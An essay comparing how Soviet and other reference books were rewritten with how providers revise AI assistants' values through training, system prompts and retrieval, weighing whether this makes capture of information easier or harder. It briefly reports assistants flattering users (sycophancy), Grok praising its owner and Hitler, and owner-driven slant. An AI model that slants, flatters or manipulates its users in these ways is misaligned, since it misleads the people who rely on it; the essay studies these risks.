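# How revising an AI assistant's values differs from rewriting a reference book

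## How reference books were rewritten and how an assistant's values are revised

People consult encyclopedias and textbooks for facts and mostly do not check the answers elsewhere. These reference works go out of date, so somebody has to revise them, and whoever does can also distort the contents to suit themselves or the people they work for. Governments and publishers have done this many times.

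The same worry now applies to AI assistants, conversational products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Many people now ask an assistant the questions they once looked up in reference books. An assistant is made up of a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to write replies, and everything added around that model. The company that runs the assistant, its provider, can change any part of it on any day.

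With both reference books and AI assistants, a few people control what many others consult. But assistants differ from books in ways that could make past abuses of that control easier or harder to repeat. Nobody can tell which from the history of books without looking at how each kind of revision works.

### Capture and correction

Capture is the use of control over revision to serve the controller's interests against the interests or knowledge of the people who rely on the source. The controller does not have to own the source. A ministry can capture an encyclopedia by pressuring its publisher, and a government can capture an assistant by pressuring its provider. Capture also does not require false statements. By shortening one article and lengthening the next, an editor may give the work a slant, meaning a consistent lean in emphasis, framing or selection, even if every remaining sentence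 is true.

Honest correction uses the same powers. The Great Soviet Encyclopedia, the state encyclopedia of the Soviet Union, contains examples of both honest and dishonest revision. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, denounced the cult around his predecessor Stalin, and scholars writing in journals and readers writing letters called on the editors to correct the history. *Knowledge is Power* (Vladimirsky, 2019) reports that in 1957 the publishing house published an extra volume, the fifty-first, with revised entries, whose biographies could now mention scientific work before the revolution and honours from foreign academies.

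That revision left readers better informed, but it also suited Khrushchev. In that year's supplement, the editors justified changes to some entries by pointing to party meetings that had also reaffirmed his position. A controller's interest in a change therefore proves little. The test is whether readers lose by it, and people can disagree about that in good faith. A provider that trains its assistant to refuse help with nerve agents frustrates a few users and protects a great many people, itself included, and hardly anyone would call that capture. A provider that trains its assistant to judge the provider's own products leniently gains at its users' expense. The same staff make both changes through the same process, so removing that process would stop the abuse but also leave every honest mistake uncorrected.

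### The Beria pages

The best-known rewriting of a printed encyclopedia came a few years before Khrushchev's speech. The Soviet Council of Ministers had ordered a second edition of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia in February 1949. Its fifth volume went to print in September 1950 with an article on Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, and a portrait of him, according to iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial*. The article called Beria "the great son of the Georgian people". Stalin died in March 1953. By July the new leadership had declared Beria an enemy, and in December it executed him. The edition had a print run of 300,000, and every set contained the article praising him.

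The publisher responded with a letter to subscribers, which the American magazine Time printed in translation. The State Scientific Publishing House recommended removing pages 21 to 24 of Volume V, along with the portrait between pages 22 and 23, "with scissors or a razor blade", and enclosed replacement pages. The fuller translation at iBookBinding adds that the reader should leave a margin when cutting, to paste the new pages onto.

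Accounts of the replacement pages differ. Time mentions pictures of the Bering Sea. Vladimirsky describes an entry on the Bering Strait four times as long as the one on the Bering Sea, while iBookBinding reports that the Bering Sea entry had grown about tenfold and gained at least four photographs. The entries near Beria's in the alphabet had to expand to fill the space his had taken, so that page 25 still followed page 24.

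The letter went out within about nine months of Beria's fall, two years before the party admitted anything about Stalin. Abraham Brumberg, who edited the American government's journal *Problems of Communism*, dates it to early 1954, iBookBinding puts it at the end of 1953, and the library of the University of California at Berkeley had its replacement pages by April 1954. Vladimirsky therefore dates the replacement too late when he presents it as a result of the criticism that followed Khrushchev's speech in 1956. The timing bears on whether the replacement was capture. The old article praised Beria falsely, and an honest article on him would have been a correction, but the replacement pages showed photographs of the Bering Sea and told readers nothing about him.

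Vladimirsky attributes the decision to the editorial board and cites no instruction from above. A board working under a government decree is unlikely to have removed a former deputy prime minister on its own initiative, but that is an inference. The editors supplied text to fill the gap, which was printed and posted to subscribers. It was left to readers to replace the old pages, and the publisher had no direct way to make them do so. Its letter only "recommends" the change. Later accounts describe stricter demands. The Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991) reports that all owners were ordered to cut and paste, and Vladimirsky writes that subscribers had to send the old entries back, a demand absent from the translated letter. Nobody seems to have counted how many complied, but some evidently did not, because copies with the Beria article survive and collectors seek them out.

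The package could also draw attention to the page it replaced, because someone asked to cut out a page will probably read it first. In TheArticle's *The importance of being Bering*, two engineers who trained in Budapest recall that a professor there, Karoly Simonyi, puzzled over the new pages, looked at the ones he had instructions to destroy, and worked out that Beria must have fallen. The story comes some seventy years late and has the page numbers wrong, and Moscow had already announced Beria's disgrace in July 1953.

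### Print that moved

The publisher needed razor blades only because the books had already shipped. Brumberg describes another case in which subscribers had to do nothing. Volume IX of the Small Soviet Encyclopedia, a shorter companion work, went to press on 28 March 1941 with 90,000 copies planned. Some copies call Franklin Roosevelt a spokesman of the American bourgeoisie, while others from the same printing call him an outstanding statesman. By Brumberg's account, Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June while the printers were still at work, the United States suddenly became a friend, and the binders put a new biography, on browner paper, into the remaining copies. The owner of a single copy had little reason to suspect that another version existed, though anyone who compared two differing copies could see the change.

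Otto Schmidt, editor-in-chief of the encyclopedia's first edition, had wanted a more general way to replace pages. Stalin's purges were turning the subjects of biographies into enemies faster than the volumes could appear. Of the twelve department editors named in the first volume, ten fell victim to repression or died. In June 1937 Schmidt wrote to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and proposed, among other things, a special binding that would let the publisher easily replace ideologically incorrect pages. The letter about Beria suggests that subscribers never received such a binding.

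Publishers with nothing to hide also revised piecemeal. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* adopted "continuous revision" in the 1930s. A column on the website CCR Voices gives the year as 1932 and describes the policy as updating every article on a fixed schedule. The publisher changed articles from one printing to the next without waiting for a new edition, so two families who bought the Britannica some years apart could own different articles under the same edition number. Once a copy was sold, though, the publisher could change it only with the owner's help.

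### Where an assistant's values sit

The user of an assistant has no such copy. The provider's computers generate each answer afresh from the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, and the text the provider's system gives the model at that moment. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make after release into a model layer (the weights), a system layer (instructions, filters, search and the like) and a surface layer (differences between the chat product and the version software developers use, or switching models mid-conversation). Providers do not publish what these changes cost them, so the costs can be estimated only to a rough order of magnitude, but they vary enormously.

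An assistant's values begin with its training data, the text from which the model first learns. The opinions that appear often in that text, and the tone in which people express them, affect what the model later treats as normal. Only the provider chooses the text and runs the training, which takes weeks to months and many millions of dollars for a leading model, so nobody would repeat it to alter one biography. But much of the text comes from the open web, so a government or company might shift the mix by publishing enough of its own material.

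Post-training, the later stage, largely determines a model's manner, values and refusals. It starts when the provider's staff write down how the model should behave, in a value statement such as Anthropic's Constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, list several ways to use such a document. Staff may use it to generate artificial training examples and later to score the model's behaviour, and the model may draw on it in its step-by-step reasoning. The provider trains the model on the examples, rewards replies that fit the statement, tests the result and puts the new weights into service. A round takes perhaps days to weeks, costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and needs a team with a lot of computing power.

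Changing the wording takes much less. McMullan and Frazier point out that these documents are in plain English, so a political staffer could mark one up without consulting an engineer. This is one reason they expect governments to try to change them. They think a US law dictating the values in such a document would largely fail under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but that the government may decline to buy models whose documents do not meet its specifications. The company that trains an assistant may therefore not have sole control over its values.

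The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. One employee with the right permissions can rewrite it in minutes at almost no cost, and the next conversation uses the new text. The change does not reach everybody, because developers who build products on the model normally write their own prompt. Abraham and Bucknall place the system prompt in the same layer as the classifiers that screen questions and answers and the routing that selects which of several models replies. They observe that current rules for AI companies concentrate on the weights, while many of the changes happen in this layer.

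When an assistant searches the web or a database, it writes its answer from the documents it retrieves. The provider decides where the assistant searches, which sites to rank high and which to leave out, and could change these choices within hours. Anyone who edits a page that the assistant often retrieves, including the page's owner, also changes its answers. These changes affect what the assistant says about news and facts more than they affect its manner.

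Personalization fits an assistant's answers to a user, based on earlier conversations or other data about that user. It has no real counterpart in print, because it costs almost nothing per user, while a publisher would have to print a separate encyclopedia for each subscriber. The provider sets the rules and the user supplies the data, often without meaning to, so the answers can change after any conversation without anyone deciding that they should.

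The system prompt and retrieval give a provider roughly the binding that Schmidt asked the Politburo for, because they let it change every copy of an assistant at once. This has less to do with artificial intelligence than it might seem. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk launched in October 2025, is an encyclopedia written by an AI, and CCR Voices cites a report in *The Guardian* that users thought it promoted Musk's favoured right-wing talking points. Those users could point to its articles, whereas a person who suspects the same of an assistant has only the answers it happened to give.

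### Statements and dispositions

Replacing pages 21 to 24 of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia changed its coverage of Beria but not its article on Berlin. A critic with both versions could list every change. Some revisions of an assistant are like this, such as when a provider adds a sentence about one named person to the system prompt. But revising an assistant's values changes its dispositions, the tendencies that shape its statements on any topic.

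McMullan and Frazier read OpenAI's Model Spec as allowing some white lies and Claude's Constitution as ruling out almost all of them. Retraining a model from one rule to the other could change its replies about a friend's poem, a business plan, a eulogy, a haircut and many other things that nobody at the provider had listed. McMullan and Frazier call such documents high-leverage because the data, training and testing all depend on them, so an edit spreads through everything a future model learns and does. That claim is stronger than their evidence supports. They rely largely on the providers' own reports, including Anthropic's report that training on its Constitution improved the model's behaviour and that the improvement survived later training. Such a broad effect does not establish that changing one sentence will affect everything the model does, or that it will have the effect its author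 intended.

The nearest example in print to a change in an assistant's disposition is the decree of 1949, a general policy that altered articles on subjects the ministers had never thought about. The Council of Ministers told the editors to emphasize the historical achievements of socialism throughout the new edition. Contributors had to cite the Marxist classics even on animal husbandry and urbanism. Konstantin Derzhavin, a literary scholar writing about Spain, was asked to cover the influence of Russian revolutionaries on Spanish ones and to add what the classics said about the country's development.

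But carrying out the policy took many people. Vladimirsky counts 15,820 contributors to the second edition. Each entry went to a subject editor and out for a second opinion, then to other departments and to staff who checked dates and references against officially approved sources. A responsible editor signed for every cycle. The work ended in 1957, eight years after the decree. By then thousands of people had seen how the policy was applied, and anyone with access to a library could collect the entries it produced. An AI provider can attempt a comparable revision with one round of post-training and a much smaller staff, and most of the resulting sentences do not exist until a user asks for them.

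### When a difference matters

Five differences between assistants and books recur in the argument about capture. Assistants converse and tailor their answers to the person asking. Their providers can update them without outsiders seeing it happen. They may persuade people better than print does. They leave no fixed text for readers to compare. And a few providers serve the whole world, whereas most encyclopedias and schoolbooks had a national readership.

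Such a list settles nothing by itself, because any two things differ and resemble each other in endless ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* defines an analogical argument as one that infers a further similarity between two things from their accepted similarities. Here the accepted similarity is that a few people control a source on which many rely, and the further one is capture. Adding more resemblances does not help much. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* gives the objection that two objects may share many properties without that being any reason to expect them to share a particular further one. The argument needs an additional premise that connects the accepted similarity to capture.

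Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, looked for that premise in causal relations. She set out an analogy as a two-column table, with one column for each thing being compared. Each row pairs corresponding features, such as the pitch of a sound and the colour of light, or loudness and brightness. Each column also shows the causal relations among its features. Besides similarity along the rows, Hesse required that the causal relations that produced the result in the first column be able to hold in the second. Known differences, which she called the negative analogy, defeat the argument only if they include something essential to those relations.

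Paul Bartha later required the arguer to make this reasoning explicit. The arguer must first state how the features led to the result in the familiar case, then give some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case and that no critical difference prevents it.

The comparison of sound and light also shows how an analogy can fail. Nineteenth-century physicists thought the lines in atomic spectra were something like the overtones of a tuning fork. The two seemed to match point by point, but quantum theory then showed that the lines had an entirely different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because people gather data that conform to it. Someone convinced that assistants are just a new form of encyclopedia may well collect every case in which an owner meddled and overlook the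 attempts that failed.

Rewriting reference books worked roughly as follows. Someone with an interest in a change had the means to make it, and the change took effect in the copies people used. Readers didn't notice, or noticed and could do nothing. Enough of them believed what they read for long enough to make the change worth the controller's trouble. A difference between books and assistants that affects none of this is irrelevant. A difference that removes an obstacle, such as a subscriber who refuses to cut out a page with a razor, makes the conclusion about books apply more strongly to assistants, while one that removes a cause makes it apply less strongly.

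Each step yields a question to ask of a book and an assistant alike, and the Beria pages give a first set of answers:

1. *What does a change cost?* The publisher had to print new leaves for as many as 300,000 sets and post them.
2. *Does it take hold?* It did wherever a subscriber cut and pasted, and nowhere else.
3. *Would anyone notice?* Every subscriber who opened the envelope would, and so did an American news magazine.
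4. *How far does it move a reader?* There is no measurement. Simonyi, if the recollection is right, drew exactly the conclusion that the new pages left out.
5. *How many readers does it reach, and for how long?* The new pages could reach the users of up to 300,000 sets, for as long as those sets stayed in use.

A change that is easy to make influences nobody if it does not take hold, and one that takes hold everywhere achieves little if readers dismiss it. The Soviet publisher did poorly both at making changes take hold and at getting readers to accept them, but it could get by anyway. The state had nationalized all 1,573 registered publishing houses in the Russian republic by 1922, so a reader who no longer trusted the encyclopedia could not turn to a competing Soviet publisher.

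## Three answers: capture becomes easier, harder or only different

People who write about assistants mostly agree on how assistants differ from older sources but disagree about what follows. Some think assistants make capture easier than print did, and others think they make it harder. A third view is that the danger now lies where experience with books helps little, so both "easier" and "harder" are misleading. Most of these writers compare assistants with social media, search engines or television, and few had the Great Soviet Encyclopedia in mind. An assistant could well be an improvement on a social media feed and still be easier to capture than a shelf of books.

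### The case that capture becomes easier

A printed book is evidence against anyone who later rewrites it. The surviving copies of Volume V show what the Soviet publisher wanted to remove, and two differing copies of the Small Soviet Encyclopedia reveal the change to Roosevelt's biography. Owners preserved this evidence simply by not throwing their books away. An assistant's answer survives only if a user saves it, and even then it proves little, because an assistant can give two different answers to the same question within a minute. If a critic produces an answer from March that differs from one in June, the provider can attribute the difference to chance or to the wording of the question, and will often be right. Someone who tampers with an assistant therefore runs less risk of exposure than someone who rewrites a book.

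Readers also see fewer other sources. *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026), a podcast episode from Liberalism.org, contrasts the 40,000 results a search engine returns for Thomas Jefferson with the one authoritative answer a chatbot gives. Even the first ten search results show readers that more than one account exists.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, describe what readers may lose by this. Finding something out used to mean searching, filtering, combining the results and presenting them, and an AI system may do all of this in a single interface. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for keeping track of where a claim came from, including who made it and whether that person saw the thing or inferred it. Source monitoring lets people discount a bad witness or check one witness against another, but a reader who receives only the finished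 synthesis has little information about sources to track. *AI as Part of Self* is a position paper, and its evidence comes from studies of automation, which found that people who rely heavily on automatic recommendations get worse at spotting errors.

Some evidence suggests that people stop at the AI's answer. *Are you there Grok?*, a mostly hopeful essay in The Argument, cites a Pew Research Center study of Google users in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared in the search results, users were half as likely to click on a link, and they ended the session 26% of the time, compared with 16% without a summary. A later study, from January and February 2026, found that the summaries raised the share of searches without any click from 54% to 72%. Both studies measured clicks and did not test whether users believed the summaries. Findlay (2026), in *What happens when we start asking AI instead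 of each other?*, argues that people who ask chatbots instead of other people also shift their trust to the chatbots and come to depend on opaque models. Findlay wants audits of what each model "knows" before machines become the "uncontested arbiters of truth".

The argument also needs a premise about what people do with the answer, and Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, supply it. Psychologists already spoke of cognitive offloading when people leave mental work to something outside their heads, such as a saved list of passwords. Belief offloading is the use of an outside resource to form, keep or revise a belief, and a belief, unlike a password, commits a person to reasoning and acting in certain ways. The paper sets three conditions:

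- *Uptake*: the person comes to hold the belief at least partly because of what the AI system put forward or how it framed the matter.
- *Formation*: the person then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- *Integration*: the belief lasts, and goes on guiding what the person thinks and does in other situations.

The formal definition requires all three, although a later passage allows that the first two may already be enough.

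Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an assistant where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly and comes to look and feel like a Waitrose sort of person, although a little thought about what mattered to them might have led them to ALDI, which is cheaper. If the newcomer had asked about prices and quality, learned that Waitrose was nearer but more expensive, and chosen ALDI, that would have been delegation, in which someone else does the research but the person makes the final decision. Similarly, a citizen who asks for the arguments on both sides of a policy is delegating, while one who supports the policy because the assistant endorsed it has offloaded the belief.

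Guingrich and colleagues acknowledge that people have long taken beliefs from books, the media and search engines. Their definition covers these sources too, so a Soviet pupil who learned to admire Beria from Volume V had also offloaded a belief. They think assistants differ because a conversation is social and the assistant fits its answers to the user. They add that most users rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to what these models are allowed to assert could shift a great many people's beliefs in one direction. Even if only a minority of users offload their beliefs, their friends and acquaintances may pick up those beliefs. The paper reports no experiment, and they call the size and direction of the effects empirical questions.

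Gary Marcus and Damon Beres argued in The Atlantic that the people who control chatbots can now do more to manipulate how events are reported, even if the bots cite journalists (quoted in beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots* and NextDraft's *Q and A-holes*). In the Taipei Times, Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, describes the move from online platforms to AI assistants as a change "from curator to editor". Facebook and Google decided which articles people saw, whereas assistants write the account themselves. He says Apple changed its AI training instructions after Donald Trump's second inauguration so that its models would not label Trump's supporters "radical" or "extreme". In LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views*, researchers who study persuasion warn that powerful people with privileged access to post-training could use it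 to influence public opinion and gain still more power.

Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, grants that people can abuse printing presses, libraries and Wikipedia too. He thinks Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, goes further because it answers in public on the social network X and helps choose what X's users see. He opens with an episode from November 2025 in which Grok rated Musk a better role model than Jesus. Musk blamed trick questions. Users shared screenshots for fun and newspapers covered the story, which counts against the view that capture of an assistant goes unseen.

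Kirschenbaum takes his answer from the journalist Heather Bryant, who could not understand how anyone who had watched Grok being manipulated could assume that other chatbots were not compromised in less obvious ways. His example is the AI in a doctor's diagnostic system, which may already follow an insurance company's model of health. They may be right, but what we see now is consistent with both widespread hidden capture and none at all.

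### The case that capture becomes harder

The hopeful case also starts with Grok. After a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, the investor Paul Graham commented on X. People on the technology industry's right attacked him for it, and users asked Grok to settle the dispute. In *Pro-social media*, Dylan Matthews reports Grok's answers that Good had not been trying to run the agent over and that the agent had not been justified in using lethal force. Many of Musk's followers did not want to hear this. Matthews writes that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

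Matthews sorts media by whether they make people's pictures of reality more alike or more different. He thinks the printing press made them more different, following the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who argued that print exposed contradictions by letting scholars compare texts that a twelfth-century monk could never have set side by side. His modern example is social media, whose algorithms show each user a different version of reality. American television news had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at the dinner hour showed one of three networks' newscasts. Matthews groups assistants with television because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user gives them some context.

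Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to the philosopher Dan Williams's March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. In a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), Williams argues that social media took influence away from experts and that language models are giving it back. He thinks the models may even convey expert opinion better than experts do. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* summarizes his view that they can answer each person's odd questions and respond patiently to scepticism without condescending. The "bureaus" are the staffs of experts that the American journalist Walter Lippmann wanted to set up a century ago. Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage* describes the mechanism as a shift in the supply of information back toward evidence, without censorship of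 misinformation. Williams treats the argument as speculative and warns that experts are often biased.

The Argument gives one reason an assistant might side with the experts against its owner's wishes: newspapers and academic publishers make up far more of its training text than of the internet as a whole. Providers also draw on overlapping collections of text, hire from the same few thousand researchers, and train their models to defer to mainstream expertise. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, put the same 15 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek, and found that they expressed liberal values even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. An owner who wants different values has to work against these influences. When xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok was praising Hitler within days and the company had to back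 down.

Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that providers have a commercial reason to keep their models accurate, because they build first for lawyers, investment bankers and consultants, who have no use for a model that gets things wrong. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a provider could keep its answers on tax law sound while slanting those on one politician.

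The best evidence that assistants pull people toward expert opinion comes from an article by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, excerpted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of responses on policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, to test how the main chatbots steer political conversations. All the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions and toward moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok pushed toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed toward the centre-left by a similar amount. On average, this held even when the chatbot knew the user's politics.

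Kotran calls the exercise a simulation, so it shows which way chatbots push people but not how far real people move. It also gives the other side some support, because Grok pushed in a different direction, which suggests that providers' choices do make a difference. A study of the effect on knowledge states its result in its title, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025).

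The argument from cross-examination applies whichever way assistants lean. A subscriber in 1954 who wondered why the encyclopedia suddenly had so many photographs of the Bering Sea could not get an answer from the page. The user of an assistant can ask why it left something out, ask for the strongest case on the other side, rephrase the question as an opponent would, and paste the answer into a rival assistant. Millions of people can do this without coordinating. A slant in an assistant therefore has to hold up under questions that nobody at the provider thought of, whereas a Soviet editor only had to make an article consistent with the articles around it. Researchers can also write a program that asks an assistant ten thousand questions overnight, which is much faster than reading the encyclopedia's fifty-one volumes.

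The economist Lionel Page (2026) makes a similar argument about experts in *Power to the laypeople!*. He says experts have intellectual market power when their audience finds it hard to judge their claims or compare them with other people's, and that they can turn this power into attention and influence. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. Raoult's first study did not assign patients to the treatment at random and excluded several who did badly from the final analysis. A second study had 80 treated patients and no control group. Few laypeople could have spotted these flaws in 2020, and Raoult often answered doubters by citing his standing as a scientist.

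Page recently asked ChatGPT a neutral question about the drug and got a clear answer in plain English. If that generalizes, assistants also make it harder to capture other sources of information, since a pupil can quickly check a state textbook by asking one. But Page asked years after the scientific argument was over. In March 2020 an assistant would have had little evidence except Raoult's results and the first objections to them.

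Cross-examination works in court partly because the lawyer has evidence from elsewhere and the witness's employer does not write the answers. A provider that trains an assistant to leave something out can also train it to give a plausible reason for the omission. Asking for the opposing case does not solve this problem because, as *Are you there Grok?* notes in a footnote, all the divergent answers still come from the same handful of models and companies. Users would also have to suspect something before they thought to ask.

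Matthews's main doubt is about sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear. When assistants do this, users no longer get the same picture of the world, and a few find support for delusions. He also acknowledges that in 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the newsman Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the American South. A medium that gives everyone the same account of events is worth capturing. The Argument concedes that such a shared reality need not be true, that someone could train the dominant AI to be hostile to liberal democracy, and that nobody yet knows who will be in control.

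### The case that capture only changes

This answer has fewer declared supporters, and some of the people who supply its premises, Faddoul among them, are more alarmed than it requires.

Tampering with a printed work changes what is on the page, as when someone removes a page, alters a photograph or drops a name from a new edition. Readers can detect these changes by comparing new editions with the old ones that libraries keep. An AI assistant's provider changes training data, post-training or instructions, which then affect the assistant's answers to questions nobody has asked yet. An archive of old answers would record some of the effects but not the cause. Libraries could keep the weights too, which would contain the cause, but librarians couldn't read it in billions of numbers.

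Faddoul argues that an owner can amplify or suppress views at every layer of an assistant, from the training data to the filters, without overt censorship. Overt censorship is still easy to notice. For example, Chinese chatbots filter out references to the Tiananmen Square massacre, as anyone who asks about it will soon find.

How much the change helps someone trying to capture a source depends on what they want. Removing one man from an encyclopedia was simple, though expensive. Removing him from a model trained on thousands of documents that name him might be awkward. An encyclopedia was a poor way to make a whole population slightly fonder of one industry, because contributors would have had to make small changes to hundreds of articles, and all of them would have known about it. A small change to an assistant's general disposition might have the same effect. On this view, capture has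 become harder for the first purpose and easier for the second.

AI answers can also become slanted without anyone intending it. In *The Memory Machine* (Verfassungsblog, February 2025), Taha Yasseri argues that language models choose likely words, which reflect the accounts that dominate their training text, so less common accounts tend to drop out. The output then enters the training text of later models and narrows it further. Users who keep meeting one version may think many independent sources agree on it, and people who disagree may keep quiet because they think they are alone. Yasseri contrasts this with Wikipedia, which has articles on both the September 11 attacks and the conspiracy theories about them, and where readers can see how articles were edited. He was writing about models that could not look anything up. Assistants now search the web, but this won't bring back less common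 accounts if the search favours common ones.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found slant even when models only edited people's texts. On contested topics, edits by models from several families nudged the texts in favour of gun control and against atheism. Those two leanings usually belong to opposite camps in American politics, so an owner is unlikely to have ordered both. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes a study in which AI summaries of history shifted readers' opinions even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions.

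Sometimes the slant comes from outside the company, without the provider doing anything to cause it. *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), an event announcement from the Washington think tank FDD, describes authoritarian governments that tailor their propaganda so that language models will cite it.

Most accidental slant falls outside capture, which requires someone to use control over revision, so one could call it a separate problem. But a provider might measure an accidental lean in its assistant, find that it suits the company, and leave it alone. Users then lose as much as if someone had ordered the slant. An encyclopedia can also slant by accident. If its contributors all teach in one country, it will lean toward what those professors take for granted. But a critic who looks only for deliberate slanting may miss a larger share of the problems in an assistant than in an encyclopedia.

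A reference book may also be the wrong comparison. In Hesse's table, changing the entry in the first column also changes the causes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists roles that AI systems may take on as they become more independent, including educator, journalist, historian, archivist and companion. An archivist influences what later generations can still find, and a companion influences how people make sense of their own lives, and both can do this without saying anything false.

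Most of the ways an AI assistant differs from a reference book also apply to a private tutor, who converses, adapts to the pupil, leaves no fixed text and can change his mind without telling anyone. The remaining difference between an assistant and a tutor is scale, since no tutor ever had the 1.2 billion weekly users that Kotran gives for ChatGPT. Families who worried about a tutor's influence asked who he was, who recommended him and who else was paying him, rather than collecting transcripts of the lessons.

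In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) compare AIs mainly to advisers. They ask readers to imagine AIs as the closest confidants of Gorbachev as the Soviet Union fell apart, or of Churchill after the fall of France, and they liken AI companies to someone hiring humanity's entire future workforce. The comparison with advisers suggests another test for capture. A financial adviser who secretly takes commission from a fund has wronged the client even if everything they said about the fund was true, and an investigator would look for the payment before studying the advice.

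MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that competition and users' own instructions will leave companies little freedom to choose an assistant's character. They answer that these limits are loose, because companies with very different cultures succeed and someone who asks an assistant how to vote may be satisfied with many kinds of reply. Constitutional crises are also too rare for competition to shape how an assistant behaves in one.

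A third comparison is with the press, which includes Faddoul's "editor" and Matthews's television networks. Newspapers have owners, often with known politics, and someone who buys a party paper can take those politics into account. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a mass of individual knowledge to something useful but incomplete. One of their examples is gross domestic product, which leaves out unpaid housework even though no one censored it.

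The answer "only different" may seem to dodge the question. If the old defences no longer work and nobody has built new ones, capture is easier for now. Marchal and colleagues do propose some new defences. They want AI systems to demonstrate their competence and make claims that others can prove wrong, and they want technical records of where information came from. Until providers adopt something like this, the objection is hard to answer.

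### Where the answers part

Someone could accept most of the arguments above and still be unsure which answer is right, because the answers depend on different assumptions about five factual questions.

People who fear capture by conversation assume that talking with an assistant changes minds more than reading a page does, and that the change lasts. Those who hope assistants will spread expert opinion assume much the same. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, predicts that it will remain difficult to change public opinion durably on a large scale. If so, owners have less to gain from an assistant, and the public has less to gain from its corrections.

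The millions of people who ask an assistant questions are a safeguard only if some of them can tell that the provider has changed something. Those who think capture is getting easier expect outsiders to mostly miss such changes. Those who think capture is only different expect people to sense a difference in the answers but be unable to find out what caused it.

A person may suspect a change but have nothing to compare that would prove it. With a reference book, two copies of one volume were enough to show how its treatment of Roosevelt had changed. When an AI assistant gives every user a different answer, proving a change requires another method of comparison. Asking the same questions many times might work, unless the answers ordinary users get depend too much on who is asking.

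The three views also differ on how precisely owners can control an assistant. Grok's praise of Hitler is reassuring only if it shows that owners cannot give an assistant the slant they want without side effects that everyone can see. It could instead have been an early mistake by one company in a hurry. Those who think capture will only be different also guess that owners will find it easier to instil a broad tendency than a single false fact.

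Finally, users of an AI assistant can quickly switch to a competitor, which Soviet readers could not do. This protects them when only one company tampers with its assistant's values. It protects them less if the competing assistants were trained on the same text, or if the companies behind them have hired the same people and given in to the same governments.

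## Whether a conversation changes minds more than a page

Economists have measured the effects of the Chinese government's rewrite of its politics textbooks, though nobody measured how the replacement pages affected Soviet readers' opinion of Beria. The textbook results show how much an official revision of a printed source can achieve. If assistants make capture easier by being more persuasive, they should change opinions more than the rewritten textbooks did.

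### What new textbooks did in China

The Chinese government introduced a new high-school curriculum between 2004 and 2010, and openly intended its politics textbooks to change pupils' beliefs. The new books presented the state's authority as resting on the rule of law and described local elections. They also taught that political participation stays orderly only under the party's leadership, and that markets left to themselves cause waste and instability. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones.

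Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, used the staggered introduction of the books to estimate the effect. Four provinces switched in 2004, and every other province except Shanghai followed over the next six years. Only pupils just starting high school got the new books. Two people from the same province, one school year apart, could therefore spend three years on different textbooks and prepare for different versions of the college entrance exam. In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces and had started high school between 2006 and 2009.

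A plain comparison of the two groups would mislead, because the students with new books were younger and came from provinces that switched early, which tended to be richer. The researchers used a method called difference in differences. Suppose trust in officials rises by 5 points from one year's intake to the next in a province that changes its books, and by 1 point between the same two intakes in a province that does not. The method credits the books with the remaining 4 points. The full model does this for all the provinces at once:

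*opinion = intake effect + province effect + β × new books + everything else*

"New books" is 1 for students who had them and 0 for the rest, and β is the effect of the change. The estimate would be wrong if something else had changed opinions in the same provinces for exactly the same intakes. The researchers checked school spending, changes of provincial leadership and local trends, and β hardly changed.

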